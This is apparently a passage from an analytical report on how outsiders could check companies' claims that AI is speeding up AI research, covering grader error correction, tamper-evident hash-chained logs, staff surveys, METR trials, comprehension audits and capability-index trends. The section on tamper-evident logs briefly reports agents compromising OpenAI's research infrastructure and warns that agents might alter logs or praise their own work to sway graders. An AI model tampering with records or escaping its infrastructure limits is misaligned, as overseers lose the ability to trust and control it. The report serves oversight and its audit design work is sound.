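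Suppose both are 90%. (All the error rates in this calculation are invented.) Of 1,000 tasks, AI really led 200. The grader recognises 180 of those, but it also labels 80 of the other 800 as AI-led, which makes 260. The grader reports 26% when the truth is 20%. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they work backwards with this formula:

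true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.26 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.80 = 20%. Other invented error rates move the answer a long way in both directions:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share when the grader reports 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 9% |
| 80% | 98% | 31% |

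When AI leads a minority of the work, most of the grading error comes from imperfect specificity, because there are many more tasks that the grader can wrongly label as AI-led than AI-led tasks that it can miss.

Anthropic's own figures rule out some of these rates, at least for the start of the year. A grader with 90% specificity would label about a tenth of all tasks AI-led even if AI led none. Anthropic reported under 1% for February, so its grader can hardly have wrongly labeled more than one task in a hundred as AI-led that month. The error rate may have been higher in August. Tasks in which AI only answered a few questions are easy to grade correctly, but by August most of the work was at the level just below "leads", where mistakes are most likely. If the share of tasks wrongly labeled AI-led rose from 1% to 5% as a result, that alone would raise the index by several points. The checker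 therefore has to measure the error rates again on each period's tasks instead of reusing February's.

Correcting the share also makes it less precise. If the checker knew the 90% rates exactly, dividing by 0.80 would widen the margin of error from 2.7 points to 3.4. In practice, the checker has to estimate both rates from tasks that people have graded. With a separate random sample of 300 graded tasks, the margin is about 5.4 points, so the checker would report 20%, with a range from about 15% to 25%.

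The 300 human grades alone would have given a margin of about 4.5 points. Because the model grader is so inaccurate, putting its 1,000 grades through the formula gives a wider margin than that. If the grader were right 99% of the time, the margin would be about 2.8 points. A check should therefore start with a few hundred careful human grades, and whether to add machine grades depends on how well the two agree.

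The range should also include the gap in the logs. If the 8% of work missing from the log in the earlier example could have been all AI-led or not AI-led at all, a reported 26% becomes somewhere between 13% and 31%. A regulator could still conclude from that range that the share has risen a great deal since February, if the February figure is sound, but not whether a company had crossed a legal threshold of 25%.

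Such a result also goes out of date quickly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings state their assumptions and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Anthropic's index rose by about four points a month between February and August. At that pace, a share accurate to within five points either way would be out of date in little more than a month.

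### Logs that reveal tampering

A company that knows which records a checker will read could edit them first. A hash chain reveals such edits. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so altering entry 500 changes its fingerprint and every fingerprint after it.

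The company could still alter entry 500 and recalculate the rest of the chain. To make such a change detectable, it sends the newest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals, such as every evening. If the company sends Monday's fingerprint to a regulator and edits one of Monday's transcripts on Thursday, the regulator can later recalculate the chain up to Monday and find that the result doesn't match the fingerprint on file. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the transcripts. Git links changes in the same way, but it also lets people with the right permissions rewrite history, and an outsider who never received an earlier fingerprint might not notice.

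A company's AI agents, as well as the company itself, might alter a log. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A developer whose agents can access the logs has its own reasons to keep copies of the fingerprints where no agent can access them.

A hash chain protects only the entries in it. It can't show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it, or whether an event was never logged. If agents ran 1,200 sessions and the software logged only 1,000, the chain of 1,000 entries would still be valid. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the missing sessions, because the numbers would run from 1 to 1,000 without a gap.

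Web browsers have a partial solution to this problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and browsers such as Chrome reject publicly issued certificates without evidence that they were entered in a public log, so issuers have a strong reason to log them. A developer could similarly set up its computing clusters to refuse any job without a receipt from the log. Jobs could still run on machines outside the system, so the checker would still need the cloud bills.

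### Reading records without exposing secrets

Developers have good reasons not to hand over transcripts, which contain unpublished research ideas, details of security systems and employees' private remarks. But as Brundage and colleagues point out, companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. Unless a regulator has legal power to demand the records, the company chooses which terms to accept.

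The simplest method is to let a few people read the records and limit what they can take away. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Developers already let outsiders read non-public material in some form. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft and gave further evidence in writing and orally. By 2026 METR was seeing a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive other data. But a checker can't sample or rerun a spoken answer as they could a record.

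Redactions affect how much the public learns from this method. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The redactions in METR's autumn study of Anthropic's research speed were much more extensive. Redaction should affect a narrow check of one figure less than a broad study, because someone who grades 1,000 transcripts needs to publish only a percentage, a range and a description of the method.

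Aggregate queries let a checker get figures from the logs without reading them. The checker writes a question, such as how many agent sessions in August ended without a person stepping in, and the company runs it on the logs and returns only the total. Totals can still reveal information about individuals. If one query gives the spending of a team of 40 and another gives the team's spending without one member, subtracting the second from the first gives that member's spending. The usual defences are to refuse totals over small groups and to add a little random noise. OpenAI's chart of agents' success rates leaves out points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, and such a rule also protects individuals. Anthropic and OpenAI already run such queries on their own records and publish some of the totals. When an outsider writes the query but the company runs it, the logs also need a hash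 chain or something like it, since otherwise the company could run the query on an edited copy.

Automated readers are also in use, mainly by the companies themselves. For a January report on how customers use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, including how much autonomy the user gave it and whether it succeeded. Claude also grades the internal work behind the 26% figure. Brundage and colleagues propose using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share with auditors directly. To check Anthropic's index, an outside checker could bring an open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download, and run it on an isolated machine inside the company. Neither side would have to give a rival its secrets, and the checker could compare the model's fingerprint with the public version to make sure nobody had swapped it.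 People would still have to grade some tasks to measure the model's error rates. They should also look for text in the transcripts that could sway the grader, such as an agent's praise for its own work.

Cryptographic proof of which model produced an output remains a proposal for this purpose. The company would first deposit a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It could then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a given output came from those weights without revealing them. Making the proof takes far more computation than producing the output, so a company could not do it for every agent session. Using a chip that signs a statement of which model it ran takes less computation, but the checker has to trust the chip's maker. Another option is to rerun a random sample of outputs on an isolated machine with the same weights and settings. Chips add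 numbers in varying order, so results can differ slightly between runs, and the checker would have to allow for small differences.

Proof of this kind would help most with claims about particular models. It could show whether the grader behind an index was the model the company named, or whether agents were using an undisclosed model in a given month. Whether a researcher used an output or threw it away would have to be checked some other way.

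Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance, with the auditor taking less on trust at each level. The first level is the best of current practice. They recommend the second, which gives auditors more access to non-public information, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. They think the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but want the leading developers to begin pilots of both.

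## What employees report and what experiments measure

Uplift can't be measured from logs, so an outsider has to ask staff how much AI helps them, or have some of them work without it and time the difference. Surveys are easier to run than timed trials, and those done in 2026 mostly put the gain at between 1.4 and 4 times. Published trials put it at between about 0.8 and 1.3 times, although even the newest used AI tools from late 2025 and probably understates the gain.

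### Polls of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's fourfold median comes from what METR calls a 130-person Slack poll. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the answers varied widely and their geometric mean was also about 4. A geometric mean gives a few huge answers less influence than an ordinary mean does. In an earlier survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, reported gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with an ordinary mean of 152%, a multiple of about 2.5.

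Random error is a small problem with 130 answers. If two-thirds of them lay between 1.8 and 8.9, the margin of error around a geometric mean of 4 would run from about 3.5 to 4.6. Who chose to answer could matter much more, because heavy users of AI are probably the most likely to answer a poll about it. If 500 people could have answered, and the 370 who did not got only a twofold uplift, the geometric mean for all 500 would be 2.4.

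Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or about exactly what the question meant. In the first weeks of internal use, some staff also credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions of its own. When Anthropic followed up each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had looked, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked mainly the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

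### Working faster and producing more value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers in more detail between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. They reported that AI made their tasks a median of 3 times faster. The survey also asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

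METR gives an example of how AI can save far more time than it adds in value. Someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand, and works the other 36 hours as before. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the person seems to be 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the week was worth little more than it would have been without AI. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take by hand, and so overestimate how much AI adds to the value of their work. The wording of the poll of 130 should exclude work like the website, but it's unclear how many respondents made that distinction.

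Asked the same question about each date, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. They may know better than others how much people overestimate AI's effect, since METR has published research on it, or they may give that research too much weight. AI may also help less with the work they do. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

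METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted the claims of two more. It thought a fifth did have agents doing a lot of productive work, but that the gain was in the amount of work rather than its value. The sample is also a problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

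### The survey behind Anthropic's February risk report

A survey can also make AI look less capable than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research to a dangerous degree. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

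METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects most strongly to the survey's answer options. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50% chance", so sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same answer as sixteen who saw none. METR also doubts that staff can judge the upper limits of a model they have spent little time with. It treats the small sample, the follow-up, and the framing as minor problems. The framing was a problem because the survey's title named the danger level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

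Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic then messaged them, after which four chose the lowest option and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have caught anyone who chose the lowest option because they misread the question.

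METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests of the model and months of public use supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage.

Anthropic asked 18 staff a similar question about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that clarifying conversations would lower these numbers, as they had before, but did not hold any this time. About the same proportion of staff gave a worrying first answer as for Opus 4.6, even though Mythos Preview is a much stronger model, so the survey gives poor warning of increases in capability.

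### What a true fourfold uplift would imply

Redwood Research objected to the poll of 130 on different grounds, arguing that a true fourfold uplift would make AI progress noticeably faster. It defines uplift by imagining that staff lose all access to AI but work faster at everything they do, including meetings and thinking. The uplift is the speed-up that would leave the company as happy with this arrangement as with keeping AI.

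If that number were 4, the company's algorithms would improve 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast, by the rule that Kwa also uses. About a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect, so overall progress would speed up by

(2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times.

That is close to the doubling that Anthropic's safety policy treats as dramatic. The post's author thinks it very unlikely and guesses that the true uplift was about 1.55, which by the same formula makes progress only 1.2 times as fast. If the uplift really were fourfold, the author would expect AI able to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

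The argument depends heavily on the exponent. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which means a fourfold uplift speeds up progress by 1.3 to 2.1 times. At the low end, the effect could be hard to see in a company's releases for a year or more. A few months later, Kwa used Anthropic's code output to estimate a figure of about 2.5, which is between the poll's figure and Redwood Research's guess.

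Redwood Research complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how it ran the poll, even though the poll was nearly the only direct public evidence on the subject. It wants a third party to question employees, managers and leaders, using the same method at every company. It cares more about reaching people who understand the different meanings of uplift than about getting a representative sample. That would give better-informed answers, but a company that chose who counted as informed could influence the result.

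### METR's randomised trials

The best evidence that people misjudge their own uplift is a 2025 METR experiment that used AI tools now long out of date. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they usually recorded their screens so METR could check that they followed the rules.

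The tasks were fixed before the coin flip, so writing longer code or splitting one job into three did not count as a gain. The study measured the time developers reported spending on each task, including changes that reviewers asked for. The forecasts also let the researchers adjust for how hard each task was.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, they took 19% longer with AI, with a range of 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They also warned that developers who know a large, demanding codebase very well may gain less from AI than other people. Only 44% of the developers in the study had used Cursor before.

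Looking back, respondents to METR's later survey put the value gain for March 2025, the middle of the trial period, at 1.3 times. That is close to the speedup the trial's developers believed they had, which the trial found to be wrong. The survey respondents were a much more varied group, though, so they may have been right about their own work.

### Why the design stopped working

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on over 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and probably a lower bound on the time saved.

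Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part for that reason. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because random assignment might require them to do those tasks without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The pay had also dropped to $50 an hour, which made long tasks without AI even less attractive.

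In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two take 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 18.4 hours with AI, an uplift of about 3. If the developer holds the two long tasks back from the trial, the trial measures an uplift of 1.1. But the threefold figure may be too high, because without AI the developer might never have spent 40 hours on those two tasks.

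Agents also made time hard to measure, since developers would start one on a task and do something else while it ran. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The reanalysis doesn't account for the tasks that developers held back. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models do speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer show by how much.

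Google ran a trial with different tasks and rules. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96 of the company's software engineers did one complex task, and that three AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The table converts all these results into uplift, so 20% less time becomes 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

| Source | Whose work | Method | Uplift |
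|---|---|---|---|
| Paradis and colleagues | Google engineers, 2024 | Timed trial | 1.27 |
| Becker and colleagues | Open-source developers, early 2025 | Developers' belief | 1.25 |
| Becker and colleagues | The same developers | Timed trial | 0.84 |
| METR | Returning developers, late 2025 | Timed trial | 1.22 |
| METR | New developers, late 2025 | Timed trial | 1.04 |
| METR | Technical workers, early 2026 | Survey, value | 1.4 to 2 |
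| METR | The same workers | Survey, speed | 3 |
| Redwood Research | Anthropic staff with Mythos Preview | Author's guess | 1.55 |
| Kwa | Anthropic staff, second quarter of 2026 | Model using code output | about 2.5 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | Poll | 4 |

Part of the spread exists because the trials tested older models, and different definitions explain some more. No timed trial has covered AI company staff using 2026 models, so nobody can say how much of the rest is overestimation.

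### Making a survey harder to distort

An independent survey should draw a random sample from a full list of research staff that the evaluator has checked against payroll. Managers would give the people sampled working time to answer. If 80% answer with a geometric mean uplift of 3, and the other 20% could have any uplift between 1 and 6, the mean for the whole sample lies between 2.4 and 3.4. If only 26% answer, with the same mean, the range is 1.3 to 5.

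People find it easier to judge a particular job than their productivity in general. The evaluator could pick five pieces of each respondent's work from the previous month's logs and ask how long each took, how long it would have taken by hand, and whether the respondent would have done it at all without AI. The last answer lets the evaluator set aside work like the website in METR's example. The questions should be worded identically for every company, and any follow-up should go to a randomly chosen group, regardless of their answers. METR recommends also asking managers and productivity researchers, because they are closer to decisions about spending on AI. Managers may feel more loyalty to the official number, so their answers are better reported separately.

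The evaluator, not the company, should hold the answers and release only totals for groups large enough that no one can be identified. Each respondent could have a code number that only the evaluator can match to a name, since complete anonymity would make it impossible to follow the same people over time. Staff may still fear consequences if their answers cast doubt on a published figure, so they may need legal protection.

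If the evaluator repeats the survey every quarter with the same wording and some of the same people, the trend can be right even if the level is wrong, as long as people's errors stay about the same size. The errors may change, though, because the longer people go without working by hand, the less they remember how long tasks used to take. Repeating the survey also lets the evaluator compare forecasts with later answers. METR wants to do this with its own respondents, who forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

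An evaluator could measure the errors in employees' estimates by having some randomly chosen respondents do a few matched tasks with and without AI, then comparing the measured times with their estimates. According to METR, only Becker and colleagues have collected both estimates and timings from the same people on the same measure. The developers in that study estimated an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 4 by that factor gives 2.7. This correction is unreliable because it comes from 16 people using old tools, but a company could calculate one from its own timed tasks.

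Surveys and timed tasks require modest amounts of money and staff time. METR paid about 70% of its respondents an average of $200 each, or roughly $49,000 in total. If 300 people at an AI company each spent 45 minutes on a survey four times a year, that would take 900 hours. Two days of timed tasks for 40 people would add 640. The total of 1,540 hours is less than one employee's working year, not counting the evaluator's own time.

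### Running a trial inside a company

A company can solve the problem that spoiled METR's second trial by making participation part of the job. Staff would list their coming tasks, and the evaluator would lock the list so that nobody could withdraw a task, then randomly assign each task to be done with or without AI. The company's logs would reveal any use of AI on tasks assigned to be done without it. Some of METR's developers said that quality differed between the two conditions, so reviewers would grade the results without being told which tasks had involved AI. It would be hard to hide this completely from reviewers who know how Claude writes code.

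An experiment on staff who run several agents at once would need to randomize a unit other than the task. The evaluator could randomly assign whole weeks to be with or without AI, then compare everything a person finished in each kind of week. METR has also considered giving different people the same predefined task, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. Predefined tasks are easier to compare but less like real work. Assigning people instead of tasks requires more participants for the same precision.

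The trial need not be large. The 2025 trial measured the change in time to within about 17% with 246 tasks. With similar noise, a trial of 250 tasks could easily distinguish an uplift of 2.5 from one of 4. It would also take little staff time if the tasks were short. At an uplift of 4, a task that takes two hours with AI takes eight without it, so the 125 tasks done without AI would take 750 extra hours in total.

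If the tasks were long, each taking a 40-hour week with AI, doing the 125 tasks by hand would take an extra 15,000 hours. That is more than seven person-years, which a company racing its competitors will not willingly give up. METR points out that such trials get more expensive as AI improves for this reason. A company would therefore be tempted to test only short tasks, and the result might not hold for the long projects that matter most.

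Trials that compare work with and without AI are also harder to interpret now. One employee quoted by Anthropic had written no code for about five months. People who are out of practice, in a codebase that an AI largely wrote, would probably work more slowly by hand than they did in 2024, and the difference would be counted as a gain from AI. An easier trial would give a new model to a random half of the staff a month before the rest. Nobody would have to work without AI, but the result would show only what the newest model adds, and colleagues who share work across the two halves would make that effect harder to measure.

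### Testing whether people understand the work

Surveys and trials measure speed and value, but a company could do well on both while its staff lost track of what they were building. Someone who supervises work rated AL4 on Epoch AI's scale can approve it without understanding it. An employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

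*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The auditors would work inside the company for months and choose what to examine, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They would first study the code and records without telling the team, then call a meeting with too little notice for the team to cram.

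In a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, the team would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed during the work. They could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. For each important part, at least one person would have to give an adequate answer. The standard would be stricter for design, software and process than for the results and their analysis. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the whole field lacks that understanding.

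The team would pass, pass on condition that it fixed a gap, or fail. After a failure, the company could not release anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team showed that it understood the work. If a unit failed repeatedly, it would lose its authority to release, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. Individuals would face no penalty, because people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

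Bodkin and colleagues counted human review comments on open-source AI projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor came to submit 2.83 times as much code. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on that much more code, comments per line would fall to about 35% of the earlier level, so reviewers may be trying as hard as before but have far more to read. The fall is weak evidence about how well people understand the code, especially if AI writes longer code, and companies' private projects may differ.

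The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which gives a 90% chance of catching a failure if one contribution in ten would fail. The pilot would take two auditors about three months (roughly 1,000 hours in total) and require about 150 hours of staff time. At the pilot's rate of two audits a week, 90 audits would take almost a year.

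The audits could help check an uplift or autonomy figure, though they would not produce one. A transcript might make the agent appear to have led an experiment that a researcher had planned on a whiteboard. If the researcher could explain the experiment in detail, that would be evidence that the transcript overstated the agent's role. If a team could not explain work that the company had classed as collaboration, that would be evidence that the company had understated the agent's role.

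Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access might go easy on it, so Bodkin and colleagues would prefer audits to be required by law, with the company unable to choose its auditor. They also acknowledge that a pilot which found no gaps would be ambiguous, because either the staff understand their work well or the auditors missed the gaps. The auditors could check their method by questioning a few people, with their agreement, about work those people had no part in, and if they passed, the audit would be too easy.

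## Inferring faster research from the models it produces

Surveys, timed trials and comprehension audits all need a company's cooperation, but anyone can test the models it sells. If AI is speeding up the company's research, its models should improve faster than they used to. Outsiders can therefore estimate the acceleration by testing successive models, though it is much harder to work out how much of it AI caused.

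### Putting models on one scale

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones solve almost all of it. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does. The statistical method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this version of it for a mathematics index:

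probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. If *a* is 1, a model one unit better succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units better 88%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. Two models that took no test in common can still be compared if other models link the tests. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

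To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the score of each record-setting model against its release date, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier. If the earlier line rises by 10 points a year and the later one by 19, the ratio is 1.9.

The ratio can be very imprecise. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from about 151.5 to 158.4, a margin of roughly 3.5 points either way. If the slope of 19 comes from two models that each have that margin, released two years apart, the ratio lies between about 1.65 and 2.15. If they were released six months apart, it lies between about 0.9 and 2.9, even if the earlier slope is exactly right. The method is therefore of little use for detecting a speed-up that began last quarter. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains how Epoch AI has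 since changed its statistics to get better-justified ranges.

Dividing slopes also assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, which degrees Celsius do have. If the points between 140 and 150 are easier to gain than those between 130 and 140, steady research will look like acceleration.

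### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies the two-line method to Epoch's index and finds that the best score grew 90% faster from April 2024. It also finds that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

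Two lines will always fit past data at least as well as one. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* therefore tested how well different trend shapes predict models they were not fitted to. It compared eight shapes:

- a single straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and for other models
- a line that may bend once
- five curves that steepen over time, ending with a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date

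Epoch AI fitted each shape to the models released up to a certain date, measured the error in its predictions for the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the test. It ran this test on its index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), the mathematics index and an index built from the WeirdML coding benchmark. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

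On every measure except WeirdML, the separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

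The measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. The acceleration also began in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to do much of a researcher's job, so a company's models can evidently start improving twice as fast with little help from AI.

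Wrong scores would distort any of these trends, and outsiders often have to use scores that developers report. Epoch AI checked one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and found no significant difference between the published scores and its own. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. But the margins of error were wide, so a company would have had to inflate its score by roughly four to six points for the difference to be significant. Six of the eight published scores were slightly higher than Epoch AI's, which would happen by chance about one time in seven. The check covered only one public benchmark, and outsiders can't repeat it for a company's internal tests.

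### Did Mythos Preview break Anthropic's trend?

Anthropic has its own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks. In the system card for Opus 4.7, it fitted a line with a slope of 13.6 points a year to its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only one point above it.

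The slope ratio depended heavily on where Anthropic put the break. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.86 with the break at Opus 4.5. It was more than 4 with the break at Opus 4.6, because the later line then covered only about two months.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites outside estimates that put the same model, Mythos Preview, on the industry's trend on Epoch AI's scale. The estimates come from converting Anthropic's scores to that scale, so they are not a separate measurement. The two results could both be right, because Anthropic had been behind on Epoch AI's index, and a jump that was large for Anthropic may only have brought it level with the industry.

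Todd thinks the most likely explanations are a fluke, catching up, or an increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Todd doubts that AI uplift was the cause, and the arithmetic supports this. The staff who built Mythos Preview had only earlier models to help them, and the 16 people Anthropic surveyed put the gain from Opus 4.6 at about 2.5 times on average. By the formula Redwood Research used, that would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, whereas Todd estimates that the jump was six months of progress in two, or three times as fast.

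Later releases make a fluke less likely. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores rose from 169.9 for Fable 5 in June to 177.4 for Opus 5.5 in September. That is about 30 points a year, more than twice the earlier rate of 13.6 if Anthropic kept the scale the same. METR, using Anthropic's internal data, also argued against a one-time jump alone. But dprkay redrew METR's published graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

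A lasting change of slope still doesn't show that AI caused it. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break in the industry's trend was really a break in OpenAI's trend. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have started large-scale reasoning training later. This explanation doesn't require coding agents to have sped up research. Epoch AI's public index shows the same two breaks.

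### What outsiders cannot separate

AI's help is hard to separate from late adoption of a known method or from growth in computing power or staff. Outsiders have poor data on computing power in particular. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that outside estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have usually been too high. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In a thread begun by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, another commenter noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

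To see how much such errors matter, suppose a company's index score rises by 19 points a year, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 12 points. An outsider who thinks that compute quadrupled would attribute about 7 points to compute and the other 12 to better methods. If compute only doubled, it added fewer than 4 points and better methods added more than 15. Overestimating compute by the same factor every year wouldn't affect the result, because the calculation uses only the growth in compute. Kaplan's statement doesn't say whether the errors were constant in this way.

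Even an exact figure for training runs would leave out the compute used for experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Epoch AI warns in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that its estimates of developers' total compute are more tentative than its usual data. If the outsider did isolate the contribution of better methods, people could still have found those methods with no more help from AI than before, particularly if the company had hired more researchers.

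Recent figures from OpenAI show how much the ratio depends on the measure. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to these figures and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, a ratio of 7.1. Epoch AI's index sped up much less. METR's tentative explanation for the gap, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use extra output.

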